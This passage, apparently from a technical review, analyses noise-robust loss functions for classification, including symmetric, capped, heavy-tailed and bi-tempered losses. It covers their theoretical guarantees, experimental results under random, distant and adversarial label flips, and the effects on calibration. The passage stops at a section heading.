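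The calculation agrees with earlier trials in which t-logistic regression withstood 20% label flips but not 30% on a problem of this type. Other non-convex losses have also done well in experiments. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports that a non-convex method withstands the Long and Servedio problem much better than AdaBoost or LogitBoost, which uses logistic loss. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) adds experimental support for BrownBoost, an earlier non-convex algorithm.

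### Is the loss to blame, or the model?

Long and Servedio blame convexity in their title, but their proof also relies on the linear model. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) already questioned whether robustness is a property of the loss, the algorithm or a combination of the two. Mansour, Nock and Williamson describe the difficulty as a paradox in *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022). Logistic loss is proper, so its expected value is lowest when the predictions equal the noisy posterior. The noisy posterior is 1 − r for all four examples, which classifies them correctly, but minimizing the loss produces a classifier no better than random guessing.

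Linear models fail here because, without an intercept, they cannot output 1 − r at all four points. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, show that the failure extends to proper losses that treat the two classes differently, and that some of these losses can produce classifiers that do worse than random guessing. They then give a boosting algorithm that minimizes the same convex losses but can build decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other models. A tree with a single leaf predicts the fraction of positive labels, 1 − r, and so solves the problem in one step. In their experiments with four proper losses, trees and nearest neighbours reached the ideal prediction at every γ, while linear models fell to 50% accuracy when γ was small. They conclude that the failure comes from the model class, not from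 the loss or the algorithm.

The four examples make this look easier than it is because they are all positive, so any model that can output a constant succeeds, including the linear model with an added intercept. If we add a mirror image of each example with the opposite label, the intercept no longer helps with a loss such as logistic loss, but a tree can still succeed by splitting on the sign of x1.

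The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Long and Servedio note that a sufficiently flexible model can give all errors an equally low loss by being equally unsure everywhere, and that boosting methods based on branching programs provably tolerate random label flips. Mansour and colleagues accept that someone who wants a linear model, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, may have to give up convexity. They also assume that the training data cover every possible input, so their analysis doesn't address the main danger for flexible models, which is memorizing wrong labels.

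### When the loss adds up to a constant

A different theorem guarantees tolerance of random flips for every model class, linear ones included. It requires a loss whose sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the model predicts. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry set out this symmetry condition for several classes in 2017. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, write it as

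L(p, 1) + L(p, 2) + … + L(p, K) = C for every prediction p.

Suppose symmetric noise changes each label with probability δ. If L is the loss on the true label, the losses on the other labels add up to C − L, so the expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − δ)L + δ(C − L)/(K − 1) = (1 − δK/(K − 1))L + a constant.

As long as the noise rate δ is below (K − 1)/K for K classes, noise only rescales the loss and shifts it by a constant, so the same model minimizes the loss before and after the labels are flipped. The limit is 50% noise for two classes and 90% for ten.

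Setting t1 = 0 in the two-temperature losses puts them to the test. The Tsallis loss becomes

−log_0(p_c) = 1 − p_c,

and its sum over K labels is K − 1. It satisfies the condition. The bi-tempered loss of Amid and colleagues becomes

1 − p_c − (1 − Σ p_i²)/2,

which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. Its sum over the labels is K/2 − 1 + (K/2) Σ p_i², which depends on the prediction. With ten classes it ranges from 4.5, when the probabilities are equal, to 9, when one class has all the probability. It fails the condition, and random flips add a penalty on confident predictions.

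The tail temperature t2 doesn't appear in either calculation. The condition depends only on the probabilities, so the loss 1 − p_c satisfies it with a softmax, a Cauchy link or a tempered softmax at any t2. A heavy tail can change which model minimizes the loss and how quickly training reaches it, but it doesn't affect whether this guarantee holds.

The guarantee is only that noise does not change which model minimizes the loss, and that model may be poor even without noise. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, also satisfies the condition, and *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) examines the accuracy of classifiers that minimize it. When the length of the weight vector is limited, the weights that minimize this loss point in the direction of the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. For three positive examples at (1, 6), (1, −1) and (1, −1), that direction is (3, 4), which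 misclassifies two of the three without any noise, although the first feature alone would classify all three correctly.

The loss 1 − p_c is also hard to train with. With two classes and a logistic link, it is the sigmoid loss, which *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (Li and Bradic, 2015) excludes from its framework for non-convex boosting. Its slope is the same at margins of m and −m, so if 60% of the labels at some input are positive, no finite score makes their gradients cancel those of the other 40%.

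For class-dependent noise, the guarantee requires a more flexible model. If an input's recorded label is class k with probability η_k, the expected value of 1 − p_c is 1 − Σ η_k p_k, which is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the most frequent label. That label is the true class as long as correct labels outnumber each kind of error, but a limited model may be unable to make this prediction at every input.

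### Bounds between the two extremes

Generalised cross-entropy, the Tsallis loss with t1 between 0 and 1, satisfies the condition approximately. Zhang and Sabuncu bounded its sum over the labels in 2018, and Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, restate the bounds. In terms of t1, the sum lies between

(K − K^t1)/(1 − t1) and (K − 1)/(1 − t1).

These bounds also involve only probabilities, so they hold for heavy-tailed links. If W is the distance between the two bounds, a model that minimizes the noisy loss under symmetric noise has an expected clean loss at most δW/(K − 1 − δK) above the lowest its model class can reach. The table applies this to ten classes with 40% noise.

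| t1 | Sum over the ten labels | Largest possible excess loss | Loss of a model that gives every class 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 11.4 to 12.9 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 13.7 to 18 | 0.35 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 18.5 to 45 | 2.12 | 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 20.6 to 90 | 5.55 | 2.06 |

When t1 is 0.8 or higher, the bound guarantees nothing useful because the excess it permits is larger than the loss of a model that has learned nothing. Amid and colleagues used 0.8 and 0.9 on their larger datasets, but with the bi-tempered loss, to which these bounds don't apply. The bounds therefore can't explain any robustness those settings have in practice.

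Bondugula and colleagues make generalised cross-entropy convex in the activations. Their method looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions whose average features are close to those of the training data. The resulting link is

p_i = [1 + (a_i − λ)/β]_+^β, with β = 1/(1 − t1).

This is a tempered softmax whose tail temperature equals t1. Because t1 is below 1, probabilities can reach exactly zero, and the link is the opposite of heavy-tailed. The training loss, λ − a_c, equals the Tsallis loss at equal temperatures as long as the label's probability is above zero. Once that probability reaches zero, the training loss keeps growing without bound. With two classes and β above 1, it is convex and falls to zero at large margins, so Long and Servedio's theorem applies to an unregularised linear version.

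The minimax method gives a bound on error. If the distribution behind the training data belongs to the set considered, the expected value of 1 − p_c is at most the worst-case loss that training minimizes. When the training labels are noisy, that distribution includes the noise, so the bound applies to error measured against the noisy labels, not the true ones.

### Why Bayes consistency is not enough

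A loss is Bayes consistent if minimizing its expected value, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, gives the classifier with the fewest errors. *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* proves that its loss is Bayes consistent, including in the non-convex cases. At each input, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are proportional to the label probabilities raised to the power 1/t1. For example, if the recorded label is spam with probability 0.9, the best predicted probability of spam at t1 = 0.5 is 0.988. Raising the probabilities to this power keeps their order, so the most frequent label still gets the highest predicted probability.

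If labels are flipped at random with probability below 50%, the true label is still the most frequent one at any input whose class is unambiguous. A Bayes-consistent loss therefore tolerates such noise when the assumptions behind Bayes consistency hold. But ordinary logistic loss is also Bayes consistent, so this property doesn't explain why one loss would tolerate noise better than another.

Logistic loss goes wrong in the four examples because the model is limited. It would give the right answer if the model could set its prediction separately at each point. A linear model has to compromise between points, and the loss determines which compromise it makes.

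A very flexible model, such as a large network, has the opposite problem. It usually has only one recorded label for each training image, and over many passes through the data it can lower its training loss by giving that label a probability near 1 even when the label is wrong. The symmetry condition doesn't prevent this, because its argument averages over all the ways the labels might have flipped, while the network trains on a single draw and can fit it exactly. Hu and Ma show the effect on CIFAR-100 and on a version of it with human labelling errors. Under several kinds of noise, test accuracy with generalised cross-entropy and another robust loss rises quickly, then stalls or falls as the network starts to fit the wrong labels.

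### Flips chosen by an attacker

A cap on the loss gives a guarantee that holds for any pattern of label flips, including flips chosen by an attacker, which may not be independent of one another. Suppose a fraction ε of the training labels is wrong and no example's loss can exceed C. Corrupting these labels changes any model's average loss by at most εC. The model with the lowest average loss on the corrupted labels therefore has an average loss on the correct training labels at most 2εC above the lowest possible.

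For the loss 1 − p_c, C is 1. If an attacker flips 5% of the labels, the excess is at most 0.10. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.5, so when some model fits the clean labels perfectly, at most 20% of the training examples can be misclassified. The limit is 34% at t1 = 0.5, and at t1 = 0.9 it exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. A heavy tail with the ordinary logarithm has no finite C, so it has no such guarantee.

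In a linear model, a heavy tail does limit the influence of one distant example, measured on the score scale that Liu used. But an attacker can use many examples and need not place them far away, since flipped labels just beyond the boundary affect t-logistic regression most. Li and Bradic therefore analyse the breakdown point, which is the fraction of bad data needed to make a method fail completely, as well as the influence of single outliers. Long and Servedio mention that some boosting algorithms tolerate even malicious noise, but only at rates that depend on how well separated the classes are.

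An attacker can also concentrate the flipped labels in one region of the input space. If most labels there are wrong, the model learns them, as it does other systematic errors, and assigns low probability to the remaining correct labels. Discounting improbable labels then helps the attacker, because the correct labels are the ones discounted. With a strongly capped loss and an ordinary softmax, correct labels at a margin of −10 have almost no influence left to reverse the error.

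Guarantees about the average also don't protect small groups, such as the trucks in the attack on the acoustic vehicle classifier. That attack flips 0.5% of the labels. Even with the loss 1 − p_c and a model that could fit the clean data perfectly, the bound allows 2% of the training examples to be misclassified, which could include about two-thirds of the trucks.

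## What have experiments with noisy labels found?

In 2010, Ding and Vishwanathan tested t-logistic regression on synthetic and real datasets and concluded that it tolerates wrong labels. Later experiments also capped the loss, first in linear models and then in neural networks. With noisy labels, these methods usually beat logistic loss, by a fraction of a percentage point to about 16 points. It is harder to establish how much of that improvement comes from the heavy tail.

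### Linear models with one label in ten flipped

Lin and Lee (2013), in *Logistic Regression*, describe the design of the 2010 tests and repeat the part that used ordinary logistic regression. The tests cover six two-class datasets. Two are synthetic: a 21-feature version of the Long and Servedio problem and a 20-feature problem named after Mease and Wyner. The other four contain census records, mushroom descriptions, handwritten digits and web pages. Each test is run first with the original labels and then with a random 10% of the training labels flipped. In each dataset, 30% of the examples are used to choose the settings and the other 70% are used for ten-fold cross-validation.

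Lin and Lee's error rates for logistic regression were close to the originals, and flipping labels raised the error most on the Long and Servedio problem. Two optimisers gave similar results, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the increase. With flipped labels, the best penalty on large weights was 128 times stronger on the Long and Servedio problem, but 32 times weaker on the Mease and Wyner problem and 64 times weaker on the web pages. A fair comparison therefore requires retuning logistic regression at each noise level.

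The 10% rate is also mild for t-logistic regression, which tolerated 20% label flips but not 30% in later trials on the Long and Servedio problem.

*Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* offers a more informative comparison because it tests two methods with the same heavy tail but different losses. Both use t2 = 1.6, but t-logistic regression uses t1 = 1, while the two-temperature method uses t1 = 0.6, which caps its loss at 2.5. The 2017 version also includes logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which uses the hinge loss. Regularisation strength is set by cross-validation for all four methods, and the temperatures stay the same on every dataset.

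Each of the six tasks again has two classes. In MNIST and USPS, the classifier has to separate even digits from odd ones, and in Letters, a–m from n–z. The next table gives test accuracy in per cent when each training label has a 10% chance of being flipped.

| Dataset | SVM | Logistic | t-logistic | Two-temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 83.65 | 84.65 | 83.76 | 84.44 |
| SVMguide | 94.56 | 93.80 | 95.42 | 96.10 |
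| Mushrooms | 98.93 | 99.90 | 99.92 | 99.85 |
| MNIST | 87.39 | 87.05 | 87.61 | 87.71 |
| USPS | 87.42 | 87.66 | 87.73 | 88.09 |
| Letters | 75.45 | 74.97 | 75.78 | 75.70 |

The two-temperature method has the highest accuracy on three of the six datasets. Its largest gain over logistic regression is 2.3 points, on SVMguide, and its average gain is about 0.6. On Splice, logistic regression is more accurate by 0.21 points, which is less than the reported uncertainty of ±0.53 on each figure. With random label flips at this rate, the choice of method made little difference on most of these datasets.

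### Flips far from the boundary

The same experiments then concentrate the flips on the examples that are easiest to classify. A logistic regression trained on clean labels gives each training example a margin, and the procedure draws 10% of the examples to flip, strongly favouring those with the largest margins. An example with a margin halfway between the smallest and largest has only e^(−5), or 0.7%, of the sampling weight of the example with the largest margin.

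| Dataset | SVM | Logistic | t-logistic | Two-temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 82.56 | 78.49 | 82.76 | 83.66 |
| SVMguide | 87.14 | 80.30 | 93.80 | 96.14 |
| Mushrooms | 99.68 | 99.52 | 98.19 | 99.79 |
| MNIST | 86.74 | 85.46 | 86.50 | 87.83 |
| USPS | 86.33 | 86.30 | 86.91 | 88.16 |
| Letters | 74.74 | 74.41 | 75.03 | 76.10 |

The two-temperature method outperforms logistic regression on all six datasets, by 15.8 points on SVMguide and by 0.3 to 5.2 points on the others.

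Both tables use a 10% flip rate, so the differences between them show the effect of distance alone. On average, logistic regression did 3.9 points worse with distant flips than with random ones, t-logistic regression did 1.2 points worse, and the two-temperature method did 0.04 points worse. On four of the datasets, the two-temperature method did slightly better with distant flips.

This order matches the influence calculations for linear models. The table below shows the gradient multiplied by the size of the margin, at the temperatures used in the experiment.

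| Margin | Logistic | t-logistic (1, 1.6) | Two-temperature (0.6, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4.97 | 1.20 | 0.47 |
| −10 | 10.0 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| −20 | 20.0 | 1.54 | 0.28 |
| −100 | 100 | 1.64 | 0.11 |

The SVM doesn't fit this pattern. Hinge loss, like logistic loss, lets influence grow with distance, but distant flips hurt the SVM by only 1.7 points more than random flips on average, and the SVM beat logistic regression on all six datasets. The paper cites an earlier theoretical result that hinge loss has the best guarantee on classification errors among convex losses for linear models. Part of the damage to logistic regression may therefore be specific to logistic loss rather than common to all convex losses.

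The results also roughly separate the effect of the heavy tail from that of the changed loss, which improved accuracy more consistently. Going from logistic to t-logistic regression makes the tail heavy but keeps the logarithm. With distant flips, this raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but by only 1.0 point when SVMguide is excluded. On Mushrooms it raised the error rate from 0.48% to 1.81%. Going from t-logistic regression to the two-temperature method keeps the same tail but changes the loss by lowering t1. This added 1.4 points on average, and every dataset gained between 0.9 and 2.3 points.

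That division is imprecise. Lowering t1 also widens the temperature gap, and the t-logistic results come from Ding and Vishwanathan's original software while the two-temperature results come from a different optimiser. Some of the difference between the two methods could therefore come from how well each program minimises its loss.

A third test corrupts inputs instead of labels by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the features of up to half the training examples. An example that moves far enough across the boundary has the same effect as a distant flipped label. The two-temperature method stayed accurate, while the other three, of which t-logistic regression did best, lost accuracy even when few examples were corrupted. Odoom and Wang found a similar advantage for heavy-tailed links over probit when they corrupted one feature of one observation.

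The label-noise tables leave out accuracy on clean labels, which makes the gains harder to interpret. A straight line separates even digits from odd ones poorly, and there is no visual reason why the letters a–m should lie on one side of a line and n–z on the other, so linear models misclassify many correctly labelled examples in these tasks. A loss that gives little weight to badly fitted examples may achieve higher accuracy just by fitting the examples that a line can get right. The abstract of the version published in 2019 reports an advantage on large real-world datasets both with and without noise, as one would expect if part of the benefit were unrelated to wrong labels. The comparison between random and distant flips largely avoids this problem because it compares each method with itself.

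### Neural networks with the bi-tempered loss

Amid and colleagues extended the comparison to image classification with neural networks. They corrupted between 10% and 50% of the labels in CIFAR-100 and in MNIST, now with all ten digits as separate classes. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 500 passes through the data and a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 for 50,000 steps. The table compares logistic loss with the bi-tempered loss on test images with their original labels.

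| Labels corrupted | MNIST, logistic | MNIST, bi-tempered (0.5, 4) | CIFAR-100, logistic | CIFAR-100, bi-tempered (0.8, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.40 | 99.24 | 74.03 | 75.30 |
| 10% | 98.96 | 99.13 | 69.94 | 73.30 |
| 20% | 98.70 | 99.02 | 66.39 | 70.69 |
| 30% | 98.50 | 98.62 | 63.00 | 67.45 |
| 40% | 97.64 | 98.56 | 53.17 | 62.55 |
| 50% | 96.13 | 97.69 | 52.96 | 57.80 |

The bi-tempered loss does better than logistic loss in every row except MNIST with clean labels. The gains on MNIST are small, because even logistic loss gets 96% right when half the labels are corrupted. At 40% corruption, though, the bi-tempered loss cuts the error rate by about two-fifths, from 2.36% to 1.44%. At 30%, it gets only 12 more of the 10,000 test images right.

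The gains on CIFAR-100 are larger. Amid and colleagues highlight the 9.4-point gain at 40% corruption in their summary, but it is the least typical. The accuracy of logistic loss drops by 9.8 points between 30% and 40% corruption, then by only 0.2 points between 40% and 50%, while the bi-tempered results decline much more smoothly. If the logistic result at 40% were midway between its neighbours, at about 58%, the gain would be 4.6 points, in line with the 4.3 to 4.8 points at 20%, 30% and 50%. An unlucky training run could explain the low logistic result, but the table has no error bars, so this can't be checked.

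On CIFAR-100, the bi-tempered loss already gains 1.3 points with the original labels, perhaps because some of those labels are wrong or because the loss regularises the network in a way that also helps on clean data. Excluding the 40% row, corrupting the labels increases this advantage by 2.1 to 3.6 points.

Corruption rates of 40% and 50% are less severe than they sound if the wrong labels are spread evenly. With half the labels in CIFAR-100 wrong, each of the other 99 classes would receive only about 0.5% of the labels for a given true class, so the correct label would still be 99 times as common as any single wrong one. With ten digits, it would be nine times as common. A network that learned the noisy posterior exactly would classify as well as one trained on clean data, so these tests mostly measure how far a network memorises individual wrong labels before training ends.

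### Stopping before the network memorises the noise

Early stopping is another way to limit memorisation, and the results already include it. For both losses, Amid and colleagues report the saved version of the network that did best on a validation set with the same level of label noise. This is a realistic procedure, since it requires no clean labels. It also works well for symmetric noise. If a network classifies a fraction A of images correctly and each label has probability δ of changing, the network agrees with the recorded labels at a rate of

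(1 − δ)A + (1 − A)δ/(K − 1).

For ten classes and δ = 0.4, this equals 0.044 + 0.556A. It increases with A, so the noisy validation set ranks networks in the right order on average, but shrinks the differences between them by almost half. Systematic errors would not preserve the order, because a network that had learned the mistakes would score higher on the noisy labels.

Test accuracy on MNIST depends heavily on when training stops. The preprint's training curves show both networks reaching their best test accuracy early and then gradually fitting the wrong labels. With logistic loss, this happens sooner and to a greater extent. After 500 passes, the gap in test accuracy between the two losses is much wider than it is when each network is at its best. Jerome Rony pointed out that early stopping improves the results with logistic loss on noisy MNIST, according to the published paper's acknowledgements.

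The bi-tempered loss thus delays memorisation but does not prevent it. The delay is useful when nobody can tell when to stop training, but someone who already monitors a validation set should expect gains closer to those in the table.

### ImageNet without added noise

Amid and colleagues also trained two residual networks on ImageNet with its original labels, using t1 = 0.9 and t2 = 1.05. Accuracy rose from 71.33% to 71.62% with the 18-layer network, and from 76.33% to 76.75% with the 50-layer network. The uncertainties in these figures range from ±0.07 to ±0.16, and the gains are about 1.6 and 2.1 times the combined uncertainty of the two figures being compared.

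The second gain amounts to about 208 of the 50,000 validation images. According to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, about 12% of the original validation labels, or around 6,000, are wrong. If a network had learned to ignore labelling mistakes, its predictions would differ from many of these wrong labels and its measured accuracy would fall, whereas learning the mistakes would raise it. The reported improvement could therefore understate or overstate the real one, and scoring both networks against the corrected labels would show which.

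These results also provide little information about heavy tails. At t2 = 1.05, the link differs only slightly from softmax when the gaps between activations are ordinary. The chosen tail became lighter as the number of classes grew, from an exponent of 1/3 on MNIST to 5 on CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. MNIST, which had the heaviest tail, was also the only dataset where the bi-tempered loss did worse than logistic loss on the original labels.

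### How the temperatures were chosen

Amid and colleagues tried several learning rates in each MNIST and CIFAR-100 experiment. For the bi-tempered loss, they also searched exhaustively over the temperatures t1, from 0.5 to just below 1, and t2, from just above 1 to 4. Logistic loss has no temperatures to tune, so they had more chances to find a good setting for the bi-tempered loss. Amid and colleagues think the comparison favoured logistic loss in another way, because they used networks that other researchers had spent years optimising for it and replaced only the loss and the link. They expected further gains from tuning everything together. Both points are reasonable, and giving each loss the same search budget would address the first.

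The published table uses one pair of temperatures per dataset, whatever the noise level. This makes the comparison more useful in practice, because people who train a classifier rarely know how many of their labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100, the pair (0.8, 1.2) improved accuracy at all six noise levels. On MNIST, the pair (0.5, 4) lowered accuracy by 0.16 points on clean labels.

The pair chosen for MNIST has the lowest t1 and the highest t2 in the search range, so better values may lie outside that range. The search also did not test a heavy tail with the ordinary logarithm (t1 = 1) or a capped loss with the ordinary softmax (t2 = 1). Either might have performed as well as the chosen pair.

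These tables compare the bi-tempered loss only with logistic loss. Amid and colleagues cite generalised cross-entropy but did not test it. In their abstract, they describe the bi-tempered loss as superior to the earlier two-temperature method. They argue for this on the grounds that the bi-tempered loss is proper and the earlier one is not, but they report no benchmark comparing the accuracy of the two.

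### Separating the tail from the loss

The next table lists the comparisons that would help to separate the tail from the loss, with temperatures in the order (t1, t2).

| Comparison | What changes | Tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (1, 1) and t-logistic (1, 1.6) | Tail and temperature gap | Linear models |
| t-logistic (1, 1.6) and two-temperature (0.6, 1.6) | Cap and temperature gap | Linear models |
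| Logistic (1, 1) and bi-tempered (0.8, 1.2) | Tail, cap and temperature gap | Neural networks |
| Logistic (1, 1) and a matching heavy-tailed loss (1.2, 1.2) | Tail, with no discounting of improbable labels | No |
| Softmax with a capped loss (0.6, 1) and bi-tempered (0.8, 1.2) | Tail and cap, with the same temperature gap | No |
| Softmax with a capped loss (0.8, 1) and bi-tempered (0.8, 1.2) | Tail and temperature gap, with the same cap | No |

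The last two comparisons would be especially informative on CIFAR-100. A softmax network with t1 = 0.6 discounts improbable labels by the same power of their probability as the bi-tempered network does. If it also reached about 70.7% accuracy with 20% of the labels corrupted, the heavy tail would be unnecessary there. If it fell well short, that would suggest the tail helps, although the different loss caps, 2.5 and 5, could also explain the gap. Running the comparison at t1 = 0.8 as well would hold the cap fixed. Each setting would need several training runs because the logistic results are so irregular.

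Tests that keep the ordinary softmax can't fill this gap, because they compare values of t1 with t2 fixed at 1 and so provide evidence about the loss, not the tail. They include the demonstration in da Costa and Modenesi's review of Tsallis statistics and the experiments with generalised cross-entropy on sign language and CIFAR-100. Their results are relevant to choosing t1 for a bi-tempered loss, but the best value with the softmax may not be the best with a heavy-tailed link. Changing the link changes how quickly probabilities approach zero and one, and therefore how strongly t1 discounts a given example.

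### Noise that these tests leave out

The linear experiments flip labels either at random or far from the boundary, and the network experiments corrupt a fixed fraction of labels. None of them concentrates the flips near the boundary, where Amid and colleagues expect the heavy tail to help most. They support that expectation with the two-dimensional demonstration, which has pictures but no error rates. A small change to the procedure for distant flips could supply the missing test, by favouring the examples with the smallest margins instead of the largest.

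Nearby flips are also more like the mistakes that human annotators make, so the 15.8-point gain on SVMguide is a poor estimate of how much a heavy-tailed model would help with ordinary annotation errors. ImageNet contains real errors, but Amid and colleagues had no corrected training labels, so they could not measure how the network handled those errors.

The benchmarks don't include systematic confusion between similar classes either, such as the recurring mistakes that Larson and Leach found in scanned documents. A method that is robust to label flips spread evenly across classes may not be robust to this kind of confusion.

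The experiments also all date from before 2020, their deepest network has 56 layers, and every task has a fixed set of classes. None involves fine-tuning a language model, where the classes may be tens of thousands of possible next words, or learning from human preferences, where they may be just two competing answers. The number of classes strongly affects how a tempered softmax behaves, so the temperatures that worked on ten digits or a hundred kinds of object are at most a starting point for these uses.

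## What happens to calibration?

Suppose a mail filter deletes any message to which it assigns at least a 0.95 probability of being spam. If the filter is calibrated, no more than about one in twenty deleted messages is legitimate. Methods that resist wrong labels can be miscalibrated for three reasons. First, the loss may be lowest at a prediction other than the true probability. Second, the recorded labels may have different probabilities from the true classes, which gives even a proper loss the wrong target. Third, a model with limited data, training or flexibility may never reach its target. A heavy tail affects how close the model gets to the target set by the loss and the labels.

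Theory papers also use "calibration" in another sense. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimizing its expected value at each input gives the Bayes-optimal decision, even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. The focal loss multiplies log loss by a power of 1 − p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of the recorded label. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that this loss is classification-calibrated but not strictly proper, and that it can produce both overconfident and underconfident classifiers.

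The two senses of calibration are connected when decisions use thresholds other than 0.5. For two classes and a smooth, invertible link, *Composite Binary Losses* proves that a loss gives correct decisions at every threshold if and only if it is strictly proper. A filter with a threshold of 0.95 needs that stronger property, or a correction that restores it.

### The target of each loss

A loss is strictly proper if the true probabilities are its only minimiser. According to *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018), log loss and squared loss are strictly proper, but absolute loss is not. For a single recorded label, absolute loss is 2(1 − p_c), which is twice the Tsallis loss at t1 = 0.

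Robit regression and t-logistic regression both use log loss, so their losses are strictly proper however heavy the tail is. A heavy-tailed link can produce any set of positive probabilities, just as softmax can, so the probabilities that minimize expected loss are the same for both, although the activations that produce them differ.

Lowering t1 in the Tsallis loss does change them. Let η_k be the probability that the label is class k. The expected loss is

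−Σ η_k log_t1(p_k),

and a small increase in p_k lowers it at the rate η_k p_k^(−t1). At the minimum, this rate must be the same for every class. Otherwise, moving probability from one class to another would lower the loss further. So p_k^t1 is proportional to η_k, which gives

p_k = η_k^(1/t1) / Σ η_j^(1/t1).

With t1 = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 become 0.64 and 0.04, which normalise to 0.94 and 0.06. The table gives the prediction that minimises the loss for two classes.

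| True probability | t1 = 0.9 | t1 = 0.8 | t1 = 0.5 | t1 = 0.3 | t1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.990 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.988 | 0.9993 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.9999 | 0.9999998 | 0.91 |

The tail temperature t2 doesn't appear in the derivation, so generalised cross-entropy, which has t2 = 1, has the same distortion. Its common setting q = 0.7 corresponds to the column for t1 = 0.3. Bondugula and colleagues derive the same exponent for their minimax version. The last column applies to the heavy-tailed matching loss with t1 = t2 = 2, which makes predictions underconfident.

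*Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* traces the distortion to a sampling step. The Tsallis divergence between the true and predicted distributions is lowest when they are equal, but it weights each class k by η_k^t1, where η_k is the true probability of that class. Training instead weights each class by how often its label is recorded, which is η_k. The training loss is therefore minimised by a tempered version of the true distribution.

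At t1 = 0.5, a message that the filter scores at 0.95 has a true spam probability of only 0.81, so nearly one in five messages right at the threshold would be legitimate.

The escort distribution with exponent t1 (not t2, the exponent used in the training gradient) undoes the distortion. Raising 0.94 and 0.06 to the power 0.5 and renormalising gives 0.80 and 0.20 again. This correction requires no extra data, because t1 is known from training. Dividing the activations by a temperature of 1/t1 has the same effect with an ordinary softmax but not with a tempered softmax, where the power must be applied to the probabilities themselves.

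*Calm Composite Losses* (Bao and Charoenphakdee, 2025) describes similar corrections for several other improper losses, using an appropriate link to convert their outputs into true class probabilities. All these corrections assume that training has reached the minimiser. If it hasn't, correcting for the distortion predicted by theory can leave an error or even add one.

### How the bi-tempered loss stays proper

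With three or more classes, log loss is essentially the only strictly proper loss that depends on nothing but the probability of the recorded label. A capped loss can therefore be strictly proper only if it also takes the other probabilities into account. The extra term in the bi-tempered loss does this. Leaving out a constant, the expected loss is

−Σ η_k log_t1(p_k) + Σ p_k^(2−t1) / (2 − t1),

and its derivative with respect to p_k is

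p_k^(−t1) (p_k − η_k).

This is zero for every class when the predictions equal the true probabilities. Any other prediction has a higher expected loss, by exactly the Bregman divergence between the true and predicted distributions.

When t1 = 0.5 and the true probability is 0.80, moving the prediction from 0.80 to 0.94 lowers the expected Tsallis loss from 0.390 to 0.351. The same move raises the expected bi-tempered loss from 0.260 to 0.302, because that loss includes an extra term that penalises concentrated predictions.

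Amid and colleagues explain properness in terms of sampling. The part of the divergence that involves the true distribution is a plain average over labels, so recorded labels estimate it without bias, and the extra term depends only on the model's predictions. This argument doesn't depend on t2, so the loss is proper with a softmax or with a tail of any weight.

| Loss | Example (t1, t2) | Strictly proper | Best prediction for a true 0.80 |
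|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | (1, 1) | Yes | 0.80 |
| t-logistic | (1, 2) | Yes | 0.80 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | (0.5, 1) | No | 0.94 |
| Tsallis, capped, heavy tail | (0.5, 2) | No | 0.94 |
| Tsallis, matching, heavy tail | (2, 2) | No | 0.67 |
| Bi-tempered | (0.5, 2) | Yes | 0.80 |

### Wrong labels move the target

The "true" probabilities in these derivations are those of the recorded labels. If 20% of labels flip at random, a message with a 0.99 chance of being spam has a spam label with probability

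0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.794.

A flexible model that minimises a proper loss will predict 0.794. This is calibrated to the training labels, since 79.4% of such messages are labelled spam, but badly underconfident about whether the messages are actually spam. No prediction can exceed 0.8, so a filter with a threshold of 0.95 would never delete anything. This holds for logistic loss, t-logistic loss and the bi-tempered loss.

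*Being Properly Improper* (Sypherd, Nock and Sankar, 2021) uses this as an argument for improper losses. Random label flips pull probabilities towards 0.5, and a Tsallis loss with t1 below 1 pushes them away, so the two errors partly cancel. The exponent that would recover the true probability at a given input is the log-odds of that probability divided by the log-odds of the noisy one. The next table applies this formula to 20% flips.

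| True probability | Probability of the matching label | Tsallis prediction, t1 = 0.5 | t1 that would recover the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| 0.999 | 0.7994 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

At this noise level, t1 = 0.5 is accurate up to a true probability of 0.90. Above that it underestimates the probability, because the right exponent varies between inputs. Sypherd and colleagues prove that for any noise that pulls probabilities towards 0.5 without crossing it, some fixed exponent above 1 does better than log loss. Choosing a good exponent requires some knowledge of the noise. With clean labels, for example, t1 = 0.5 would turn a true probability of 0.80 into 0.94.

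The escort correction removes this accidental benefit along with the distortion. Applying it to the third column gives the second column, whose probabilities are accurate for the noisy labels but not for the true classes of the messages. Anyone who uses the correction on a model trained with noisy labels still has to correct for the noise.

### When a known flip rate allows a correction

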